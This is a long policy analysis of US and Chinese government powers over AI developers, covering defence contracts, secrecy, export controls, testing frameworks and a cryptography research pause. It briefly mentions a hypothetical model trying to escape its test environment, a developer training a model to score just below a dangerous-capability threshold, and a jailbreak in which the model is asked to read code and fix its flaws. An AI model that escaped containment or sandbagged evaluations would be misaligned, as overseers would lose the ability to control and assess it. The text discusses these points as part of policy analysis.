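Hegseth's two threats were inconsistent, because an order under the Act would treat Claude as essential to the military, while a supply chain designation treats it as something to remove. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026) concludes that the administration probably believed neither and was using both to bargain. Lin also treated the earlier threat as evidence that the Pentagon did not really expect sabotage.

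The Pentagon can reasonably answer that the more the military relies on Claude, the more damage Anthropic could do by withdrawing or altering it. That makes the two descriptions of Anthropic compatible, but it does not justify both remedies. If officials truly feared that Anthropic would tamper with its next model, forcing the company to build one would be reckless.

The Pentagon's conduct fits the bargaining explanation better. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that he had many other suppliers, which weakens any claim that he had to compel Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and agencies began preparing to use it.

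### What China can compel

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. They must also keep secret what they learn about that work. Intelligence agencies can ask a company for help, and anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The law does not specify what help a company must give, so it is unclear whether an agency could make an AI developer hand over its weights or retrain a model.

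Western officials often describe Article 7 as a power to take anything from any Chinese company. Chinese officials reply that the same law requires intelligence agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. The law does say this, but it is not very reassuring. A company that thinks an agency has exceeded its powers can complain to the authorities, but the law does not give it an appeal to an independent court.

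China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 is closer to Title I of the Defense Production Act. The national legislature's standing committee can order mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat. The state can then requisition facilities, equipment, premises and other goods. Companies must accept the requisition, and the state owes compensation. This list clearly covers data centers, but it is less clear whether it covers model weights.

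An American president can use the Defense Production Act without declaring a mobilisation. In peacetime, this gives him a clearer formal power to make an AI company fill a military order first than Beijing has under the Mobilisation Law. The Chinese government may not need to issue a formal order, since it controls licences and much of the funding that AI companies depend on.

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which Chinese authorities used either law on an AI company. In June 2025 a senior US official told reporters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the company was compelled. A company that revealed a request under the intelligence law could be committing an offence, whereas Anthropic was able to answer the Pentagon's ultimatum publicly within two days.

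### From compulsion to secrecy

The Defense Production Act can move information to where secrecy rules apply, although the Act itself does not make anything secret. If a president revived the 2023 reporting rule, developers would almost certainly ask for confidential treatment, because the reports would contain trade secrets. If one report described a model that had tried to escape its test environment, the company and a few officials would know, but other developers might not, and officials could classify their own analysis of the incident.

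If a rated order required Anthropic to retrain Claude for the Pentagon, officials could classify the new model's weights, abilities and test results, as they can with other sensitive work produced for the government. The commercial Claude would stay unclassified even if the two models were nearly identical. Anthropic might be free to announce that it had received the order, but not to describe the model it had built.

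The dispute could also make companies more secretive even if the government never orders them to be. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar punishment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate. The next developer that objects to a military use of its model may settle the matter privately. The public, and perhaps Congress, would then never learn what the Pentagon had asked for or what the company had agreed to.

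## Secret defence work by private firms: US classified contracts and China's military-civil fusion

An American AI company can also bring its work under secrecy voluntarily by signing a classified contract, one it cannot carry out without access to classified information. What the company produces under the contract can become secret too. Since July 2025 the Pentagon has signed agreements with most of the leading American AI developers, and in 2026 it began extending them to its classified networks. China draws civilian companies and universities into defence work through military-civil fusion, its policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement. The Chinese military publishes many notices about what it buys, so outsiders know more about some of its AI projects than about the American agreements.

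### How an American company takes on classified work

A company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that it needs classified information for a specific project. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company. The senior manager, the security officer and the official who watches for insider threats need personal clearances at the same level as the facility. The engineers on the project also need clearances, which normally only US citizens can get.

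The agency also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. A company must report any foreign holding of 5% or more of its shares, along with other foreign ties such as loans and directors. Foreign money does not automatically disqualify the company. If the investor has little power, a board resolution that shuts the investor out of classified matters may be enough. An investor that controls the company may have to hand its voting rights to government-approved American citizens. These rules matter for AI because several leading developers have raised money from investors in the Gulf states.

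Each classified contract comes with a security specification, Form DD 254, which sets out the level of clearance the work requires, where the company may see or store classified material, and which guides its staff must follow when they mark what they produce. They apply classification decisions that government officials have already made, and refer anything the guides don't cover to the contracting agency. The company also needs approval before it tells the public about the work.

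Under the usual defence procurement rules, a company keeps ownership of the software it writes and the government gets a licence, which is broadest if the government paid for all of the development. A company could therefore own a model it had adapted for the Pentagon, but secrecy rules could still forbid it to sell the model elsewhere, publish it or describe what it can do.

Signing a classified contract does not make the rest of a company's research secret. Under US industrial security rules, officials can classify something a contractor developed outside a classified contract only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already seen, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. Google can therefore do secret work and still publish ordinary AI research. The boundary is less clear for individual researchers. Someone who returns from a classified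 project to a commercial one may find it hard to show that a new idea does not draw on the secret work.

### The agreements since 2025

Officials were using language models on classified networks before the largest developers had signed any agreements with the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) described officials trying out Defense Llama in several classified environments, for tasks like combat planning. Scale AI, a data company, made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3, which means training it further on selected material. Because Llama 3 is an open-weight model, Scale AI could start from a capable model instead of building its own.

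By August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, was running OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network earlier that year (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) made the first large awards to frontier developers on 14 July 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses such as logistics, intelligence analysis and "warfighting". In September Scale AI received a five-year deal covering top secret networks, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025).

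The table lists these awards and the main agreements that followed.

| Date | Companies | Work | Public value |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Prototypes of AI tools for the armed forces | Up to $200 million each |
| September 2025 | Scale AI | Data preparation and AI software, including on top secret networks | Up to $100 million, with a first project of $40.7 million |
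| February 2026 | xAI and OpenAI | Use of their models on classified networks | None given |
| May 2026 | SpaceX (now including xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | AI models and computing on classified networks | None given |
| Close to signing in May 2026 | Anthropic | Continued access to its models for the National Security Agency | Classified |

The deals have so far been smaller than their ceilings suggest. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that the Pentagon had legally committed only $2 million under OpenAI's $200 million agreement by about March 2026. A separate $3.5 million contract to train US Cyber Command staff to use OpenAI's platform had attracted almost no attention.

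In mid-February 2026, the US military could use Anthropic's Claude on its classified systems through the data analysis company Palantir. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available only on unclassified systems, where their developers had lifted the models' usual safeguards. The Pentagon then clashed with Anthropic over limits on military use and turned to the company's competitors.

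The May announcement covers two levels of network. Impact Level 6 holds information classified up to Secret, and Impact Level 7 is more sensitive, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, described all eight companies as frontier AI companies. That description is loose, because Oracle and some of the others mainly supply computing, and Reflection had not publicly released a model. The Pentagon added Oracle to the list a few hours after the first announcement.

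In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of its classified work had moved from Claude to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that users of Maven, a Palantir system that helps to choose targets, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had an obvious interest in the switch looking successful. Still, the switch suggests that the military can replace a frontier model on classified systems within months, at least if it already deals with several suppliers.

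In May the White House authorised the NSA to keep using Anthropic's Mythos model while the two sides finished a classified contract, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), which reprinted a *New York Times* report. Officials said the contract would keep the model away from Americans' data and would omit the "any lawful use" wording that Anthropic had refused to accept from the Pentagon. The public knows about this contract only because officials talked to reporters.

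### What outsiders know about the terms

Most of what is public about the contracts comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the news site The Intercept. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages obtained through the suit, many of them heavily redacted. The pages cover the four agreements of July 2025 and some later changes. Only one document, OpenAI's, concerned use on classified networks.

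Under all four agreements, the companies can receive briefings on military missions and threats, and sets of test questions for military uses. In return, they brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, where the technology is going and what risks the next models may bring. Officials may therefore hear about a frontier model's dangers well before the public does. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, and says independent assessors would serve the public better. Her objection is stronger when the assessment is secret, because outside experts then cannot point out what the company missed.

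OpenAI published some of its contract terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The quoted clauses allow all lawful uses but prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans and the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. The company says that it supplies the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software on them and keeps cleared staff involved, so that it can check whether the Pentagon respects these limits. In the version of the contract that The Intercept obtained, the government had redacted the entire "System Oversight" section, which could help outsiders judge that claim.

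Outsiders have not been able to establish which text of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is final. In one released document, the Pentagon asked for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed this was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said days later that it was not the final version. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. This may well be true, but neither side has released the final text, and the matching passage in the next version of the contract is blacked out.

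Senator Elizabeth Warren, a member of the Armed Services Committee, complained in a letter of 6 July 2026 that the Pentagon had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of the May agreements (Warren 2026). She requested the full contracts with all eight companies and asked whether their terms were the same and what they permitted on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon may have briefed some committee leaders in private, but Warren's letter suggests that the agreements are hidden from some of the legislators who oversee the department, as well as from the public.

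### Whether models learn from classified data

A model can work with secret documents without being trained on them. A common method is retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in a store of documents and adds them to the user's question. Fortune (2026) describes companies that build such systems around commercial models so that organisations can use AI without exposing their secrets. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the model retains nothing from the passages once they are gone from its input.

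Training on the documents changes a model's weights. A model trained on thousands of intelligence reports might interpret new ones better, but it might also memorise parts of the old ones and repeat them to someone not cleared to read them. Officials would probably have to treat the new weights as at least as secret as the reports.

In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train models on classified data, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report based on an unnamed defence official. The plans were still under discussion, according to the same report, which beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes at length. The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, says that a copy of a company's model would be trained in a data centre approved for secret work. The Pentagon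 would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials first wanted to test how well the models did with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

The nuclear weapons laboratories have built something similar on a smaller scale. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) explains how Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore jointly trained a prototype language model called Chandler without pooling their data. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own data, then software averaged the three sets of weights and sent the result back for another round. The laboratories describe the data as unique and hard to share, which does not necessarily mean it is classified. But an official at the National Nuclear Security Administration said the agency would need a lasting ability to train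 and retrain models on its classified datasets, and it has since announced a cloud system that can process nuclear secrets.

There is no public confirmation that a leading developer has trained a frontier model on classified data. Smaller efforts have probably happened already, since Scale AI's *From Prototype to Production* advertises that government users can fine-tune models on their own classified information with the company's platform.

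Outsiders would see very little of such training. Fine-tuning needs a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, so it would hardly show up in electricity use or chip purchases. The public would know which commercial model had been adapted, and might find a contract notice or a job advertisement for researchers with security clearances. Neither the public nor most of the developer's employees would know what the adapted model could do, how it performed in tests or whether it had caused an accident.

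Training a frontier model from scratch in secret would be much harder. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in May 2026 the US intelligence agencies did not have enough Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips on their classified networks even to run the newest versions of ChatGPT. These networks use physically separate data centers, which take a long time to build. The agencies were therefore unlikely to be secretly training a rival model on those networks.

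The shortage may not last. The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy chips and the infrastructure to run them, and redirected another $800 million to get some computing power sooner. At recent prices, $9 billion would probably buy more computing power than 100,000 H100s, the size of facility that *How to Catch a GPU* describes as difficult to conceal. The request still needed Congress's approval when it leaked.

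### Military-civil fusion as a set of tools

Military-civil fusion is a Communist Party policy, not a single law or agency. In January 2017 the Party's Politburo set up a central commission, headed by Xi Jinping, to direct it. As a party body, the commission can coordinate ministries, provinces and the armed forces, but companies' legal duties come from other rules. The commission was prominent in its first two years. Since then, officials have used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less in public and talked more about an "integrated national strategic system". They may have wanted to avoid the attention the old phrase attracted in Washington. The Party does not seem to have announced the commission's dissolution, but there is little public evidence of what the commission does now. China's legislature added a general military-civil fusion law to its agenda in 2018 but does not appear to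 have passed one.

The policy's most visible tool is procurement. In 2015 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, opened a website to advertise what it needs, so that companies outside the state defence industry can bid. Binding military regulations govern how the PLA buys equipment, but the aim of buying more of it from civilian companies is only a policy.

China's State Secrets Law requires companies that do secret weapons research or production to pass a review and obtain a secrecy qualification. Its grade determines how secret a company's work can be, much like an American facility clearance. Under rules issued in 2016, a company could have no foreign controlling shareholder and no direct foreign investment, and indirect foreign investment could not exceed 20%. Its leaders and everyone on the secret work had to be Chinese nationals without permanent residence abroad, and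 could not be married to foreigners. The rules treated Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as foreign.

These conditions are less flexible than the American ones, which let a company with foreign owners qualify if it limits their influence. Many Chinese AI companies have taken money from foreign venture capital funds or set up offshore holding companies to list in Hong Kong. Such a company might have to do secret work through a separate subsidiary with only Chinese owners, or leave it to a contractor that already has the qualification.

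Joint laboratories and state funding are mostly matters of policy rather than law. Universities set up defence laboratories with military sponsors, as Tsinghua University did for military AI in 2018. State-backed investment funds buy shares in companies whose products have both civilian and military uses. An agreement with a laboratory or fund can bind its parties, but no law requires a private AI company to sign one. A company or university that takes part in secret work is fully subject to the secrecy rules.

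### What the Chinese contract notices record

The best public evidence on who supplies AI to the PLA comes from the PLA's own contract award notices. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards published between January 2023 and December 2024. The notices named 1,560 different winners. CSET focused on 338 of them, which Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China’s army to rival the US* describes as the repeat winners, and sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies from outside the established defence industry.

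CSET concludes that the established defence industry still leads, but that nontraditional vendors and research institutions also play a considerable part. Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts. That is a little under half of the roughly 1,635 contracts that went to repeat winners, assuming the 764 covers only repeat winners and each notice had one winner. The other 1,222 organisations, more than three quarters of all winners, won one contract each, so most of the PLA's AI suppliers seem to sell to it only occasionally.

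Some civilian institutions are much more involved. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of China's leading universities, won 14 public military AI contracts in the two years. According to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, the contracts included work on tracking fast-moving targets, designing underwater drones and making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies. These descriptions are detailed, and the military itself published the awards.

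The notices leave out secret contracts, which probably include the most advanced work. State-owned defence companies already have the clearances and military contacts for such work, so the published sample may overstate the share that goes to newcomers. Counting contracts also gives a small software job the same weight as a large weapons programme, and an award does not show that the supplier delivered something useful. The sample ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released its R1 model and Chinese demand for language models rose sharply, so it is a poor guide to how the PLA uses them now.

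*China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in the same two years. It found that the PLA was seeking AI for every domain of warfare, including software to help commanders decide, tools to improve sensors and ways to combine data from many sources. McFaul had called the "sheer ambition" of the projects surprising when CSET published the earlier study of awards. The new study doesn't independently confirm the earlier one, because both rely on notices that the PLA chose to publish in the same period. A request also shows only that a military unit wanted something, not that anyone could build it.

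CSET's earlier study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), found a larger role for private companies. Most of the suppliers in the 343 AI equipment contracts it examined from 2020 were private technology companies. The two studies used different samples, and many small private suppliers can outnumber a few state conglomerates that win more contracts each, so the difference in their findings does not necessarily mean that state companies have since regained ground.

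### Pipeline or obstacle course

American officials have often said that military-civil fusion gives the PLA whatever Chinese companies and universities invent. The State Department said in 2020 that the policy was meant to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. If the policy has succeeded, any Chinese AI company should count as a potential part of the military, and foreigners should be wary of working with any of them.

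Sceptics think this confuses the aim with the result. State defence conglomerates have decades of contacts with military buyers and build most of the ships, aircraft and missiles that new software has to work with. They have little reason to share contracts. A newcomer needs a secrecy qualification and often several other certificates before it can bid for serious work, and it may give up if civilian customers pay sooner. The Party set up a commission under its top leader because ministries and state companies were not cooperating enough.

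The contract evidence is closer to the sceptics' view. It suggests that state companies still dominate the market, and most suppliers have only one contract, which would not be expected if there were a seamless pipeline. But companies from outside the defence industry won hundreds of contracts in two years, which suggests that the market has opened up a good deal and that the barriers are lower than some sceptics think.

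This dispute matters less for language models than for drones or sensors. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers release open-weight models, which a PLA unit can use without a contract or the developer's knowledge. Scale AI similarly built Defense Llama for the American military on Meta's model. Fusion would matter more if a leading Chinese laboratory developed a model for the PLA and kept it secret. The published notices cannot rule this out, because they would almost certainly omit such a contract.

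### What stays public

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Award notices | Federal databases list ordinary contracts, but the main spending site omits the AI prototype agreements | The PLA publishes many AI-related awards and requests, but not secret ones |
| Contract texts | Lawsuits can force the release of redacted versions | There is no comparable way to obtain military contracts |
| Budgets | The Pentagon publishes detailed budgets without the secret programmes | The government publishes a defence total with little detail |
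| Papers | Researchers publish unclassified work, and contractors need approval to describe classified projects | Researchers publish openly unless a secrecy review stops them |
| Company filings | Listed companies report important contracts but may leave out classified information | Listed companies may withhold state secrets and often conceal the names of military customers |

Judging by award notices alone, the Chinese military is more open than the Pentagon about its AI suppliers. The Pentagon's agreements with frontier developers are "other transactions", which are flexible and fall outside the normal procurement rules. Poulson explains that USASpending, the government's main public spending site, does not cover them. They did appear in a second federal database that anyone could search without an account, but in late February 2026 the government began redirecting visitors to a site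 that requires a login to see records like OpenAI's Cyber Command contract.

Other American sources partly make up for this. The 400 pages that The Intercept obtained came from a lawsuit, and nobody could sue the PLA for such records. Congress also has to approve military spending, so a large secret project needs the consent of people outside the executive branch, some of whom may oppose it. China's legislature has not rejected a budget in public, and Chinese reporters cannot safely publish a leak about secret military purchases.

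Company filings are of limited use in either country. Google's parent company has yearly revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars, so it would have little reason to tell investors about a $200 million defence agreement even if none of it were secret. DeepSeek is not listed on a stock exchange and publishes no accounts.

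## US secrecy without a secrecy law: the 2026 export order, testing framework and cryptography pause

Each American secrecy power described so far requires a trigger, such as a contract, a patent application or a nuclear subject. In 2026 the US government restricted AI models and findings without any of these. In June it issued an export order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. In August it reportedly finished a framework for testing new models, but did not publish it. By the autumn it had asked leading developers to pause research on breaking codes. Congress passed no law for these measures, and no company is known to have challenged them in court.

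### The export order of 12 June

Claude Fable 5 had been available for three days when the government acted, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic had also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a limited group of customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, ordering the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

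An export order can apply inside the United States because American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A French engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office therefore could not use a model she had helped to build.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to separate foreign users from the rest. Checking the nationality of each person who logged in would not have been enough, because a company's sales software or coding agent may send requests to Claude automatically on behalf of staff in many countries, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The firm describes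 the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

The letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It consisted mainly of asking Fable to read code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, no frontier developer could release a new one.

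The government may have known of something worse, and officials had a good reason not to describe a working attack in a letter. But they gave Anthropic only spoken evidence, so the company could not easily respond and outside experts could not judge who was right. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process that Congress had set out in law.

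The models came back in stages. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic got permission in late June for a partial return of Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions terms that Anthropic agreed with the government. Officials can obtain promises that no law requires a company to make by withdrawing a product first and negotiating afterwards.

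The order controlled who could use the models but left people free to discuss them, so it was not a secrecy order. Anthropic published its objections the same day. For 18 days, though, the order kept a privately built model from nearly all of its users, including Americans, which the classification rules could not have done. It would have been much less effective against an open-weight model, because American export rules generally do not cover information that is already public.

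Anthropic would have had trouble fighting the order in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or went beyond the statute, but it would have had to keep foreigners from using the models in the meantime. Wilfully breaking export rules carries up to 20 years in prison, ten times the maximum for disclosing an invention under a secrecy order.

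### The voluntary testing framework

The framework for testing models comes from an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that President Trump signed ten days before the export order. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' skill at cyberattack and defence. The director of the NSA would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials had the same 60 days to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government would also help choose those partners.

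The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing. Just Security, a national security law website, points out that the president could not have created a licensing system this way anyway, because the order relies on no statute that would permit one and courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme with no basis in law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme, however, leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

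OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the export order. At the government's request, it agreed to start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

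A week later, CNBC reported in a story reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun to decide which companies could use new frontier models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of the administration, argues that no single step created this system. Together, though, the steps let the president set the standards for a model, choose who gets it first and decide when the public can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, he writes, every request to a developer carries an implicit threat. This view is not limited to Trump's critics. The Foundation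 for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which opposes heavy regulation of AI, had already described the programme in June as involuntary preapproval.

Conner's argument fits the GPT-5.6 release well, but he overstates it when he describes the administration as punishing companies that do not comply with its requests. Anthropic had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, and nothing public suggests that it had refused a request about the release. The order therefore shows that a company can cooperate and still lose its product, which gives other developers an even stronger reason to wait for explicit approval.

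The administration has intervened case by case, without the published standards, deadlines and appealable written refusals of an ordinary licensing system. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this a "shadow AI policy". *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The article does not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include any beyond the cases already known.

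### What outsiders can learn about the framework

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to release it, which leaves basic questions open, including which models it covers and who may read it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. This could soon matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before its launch. If British testers count as "other trusted partners", they might have to wait up to 30 days while only the Americans have access to the model.

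There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because publishing them would reveal which cyber abilities the NSA considers dangerous, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But these reasons do not apply to most of the procedure, such as how long a review takes and what a company can do if it disagrees. De Mooy (2026) pressed for answers in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* days after the August deadline, and several senators wrote to the administration for information.

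The secrecy may keep information from AI developers' own staff. Most have no security clearance, so engineers may train a model without knowing which abilities would bring it under the framework. Officials decide whether to share their assessments with developers, because the order lets them do so "as appropriate".

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, has also reportedly stopped publishing reports on what models can do. In 2025 it published a detailed evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Such reports were useful because outsiders otherwise have mostly the companies' own test results. But the government had never promised to keep publishing them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

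Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, has gone to court over the framework's secrecy. In early November The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold several kinds of records that could be relevant here. One exemption covers the advice and drafts that lead up to a decision. It would not normally protect a finished framework, because courts have held that agencies may not use it to hide the rules they apply. Another exemption covers confidential business information, which could include what developers told officials about their models, but it would hardly cover the government's own procedures.

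Classification would be the strongest ground for withholding the framework, because officials wrote it and can classify any part whose release would damage national security. Judges rarely overrule officials on that point, but they can order an agency to release whatever is not classified, so a successful lawsuit would probably produce a heavily redacted text.

### The cryptography pause

The cryptography that protects bank payments and private messages depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Someone who finds a shortcut to one of these problems may be able to read everything that relies on it. In 2024 the US government published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which depends on different problems and should withstand future quantum computers. Most of the internet has not fully switched to them.

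VandeHei reports that private talks between the administration and the developers began in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

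VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all three companies paused their cryptography work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that two unnamed people told Reuters all three had. One of these sources said Anthropic had been holding back since October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The public learned of the pauses only around the start of December, when news outlets began to report them.

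On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Three days later, in a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography in use today while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the findings to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The White House promoted the statement, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies and the government as coordinating to calm markets after a week of conflicting warnings.

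Officials may want much more control over this research. Reuters's sources said that the NSA was considering three measures and had shown them to the companies:

1. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography.
2. The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding from AI-assisted code-breaking.
3. Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

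Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Anthropic and OpenAI have already started on the third, saying in their statement that they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The other two measures would be hard to impose under current law, because neither classification nor a secrecy order covers privately funded mathematics that nobody has tried to patent. Export controls could restrict who sees an unpublished method, but they are a poor basis for stopping publication. The government could still put both measures in place through classified contracts, much as the Atomic Energy Commission used unpaid contracts to control research on laser fusion.

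### Voluntary review in 1981 and the court rulings of the 1990s

The NSA has asked for a first look at civilian research before. After the controversy over its 1978 secrecy orders on two civilian inventions, the agency looked for a less confrontational way to deal with academic cryptographers. At its request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could suggest changes, and a small committee would give an opinion if the author disagreed, but the author could publish anyway. George Davida, a member of the group who had received one of the 1978 orders, dissented.

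The 1981 system was much milder than the 2026 pause. It applied to finished papers, so researchers could still study whatever they liked. It also offered an outside opinion on disputes, and the reported NSA proposals include nothing similar.

A later case shows that a company and an individual may treat a voluntary request differently. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox, wrote a paper describing new encryption methods, and the company sent it to the NSA for review. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's outside reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer programmer and activist who had no contracts to lose and was under no order to keep the paper secret. Gilmore posted it on the internet.

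In the 1990s the government tried compulsion, treating strong encryption software as a munition that nobody could export without a licence. It counted posting the code online as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer source code is speech, and later that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals court panel agreed two to one in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

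These rulings are less decisive than people sometimes suggest. The appeals court in Bernstein's case never issued a final decision on the question, and the appeals court in Junger's case left room for regulation that serves national security. In 1996, another judge had ruled for the government in a dispute over code that anyone could export in a printed book but not on a disk.

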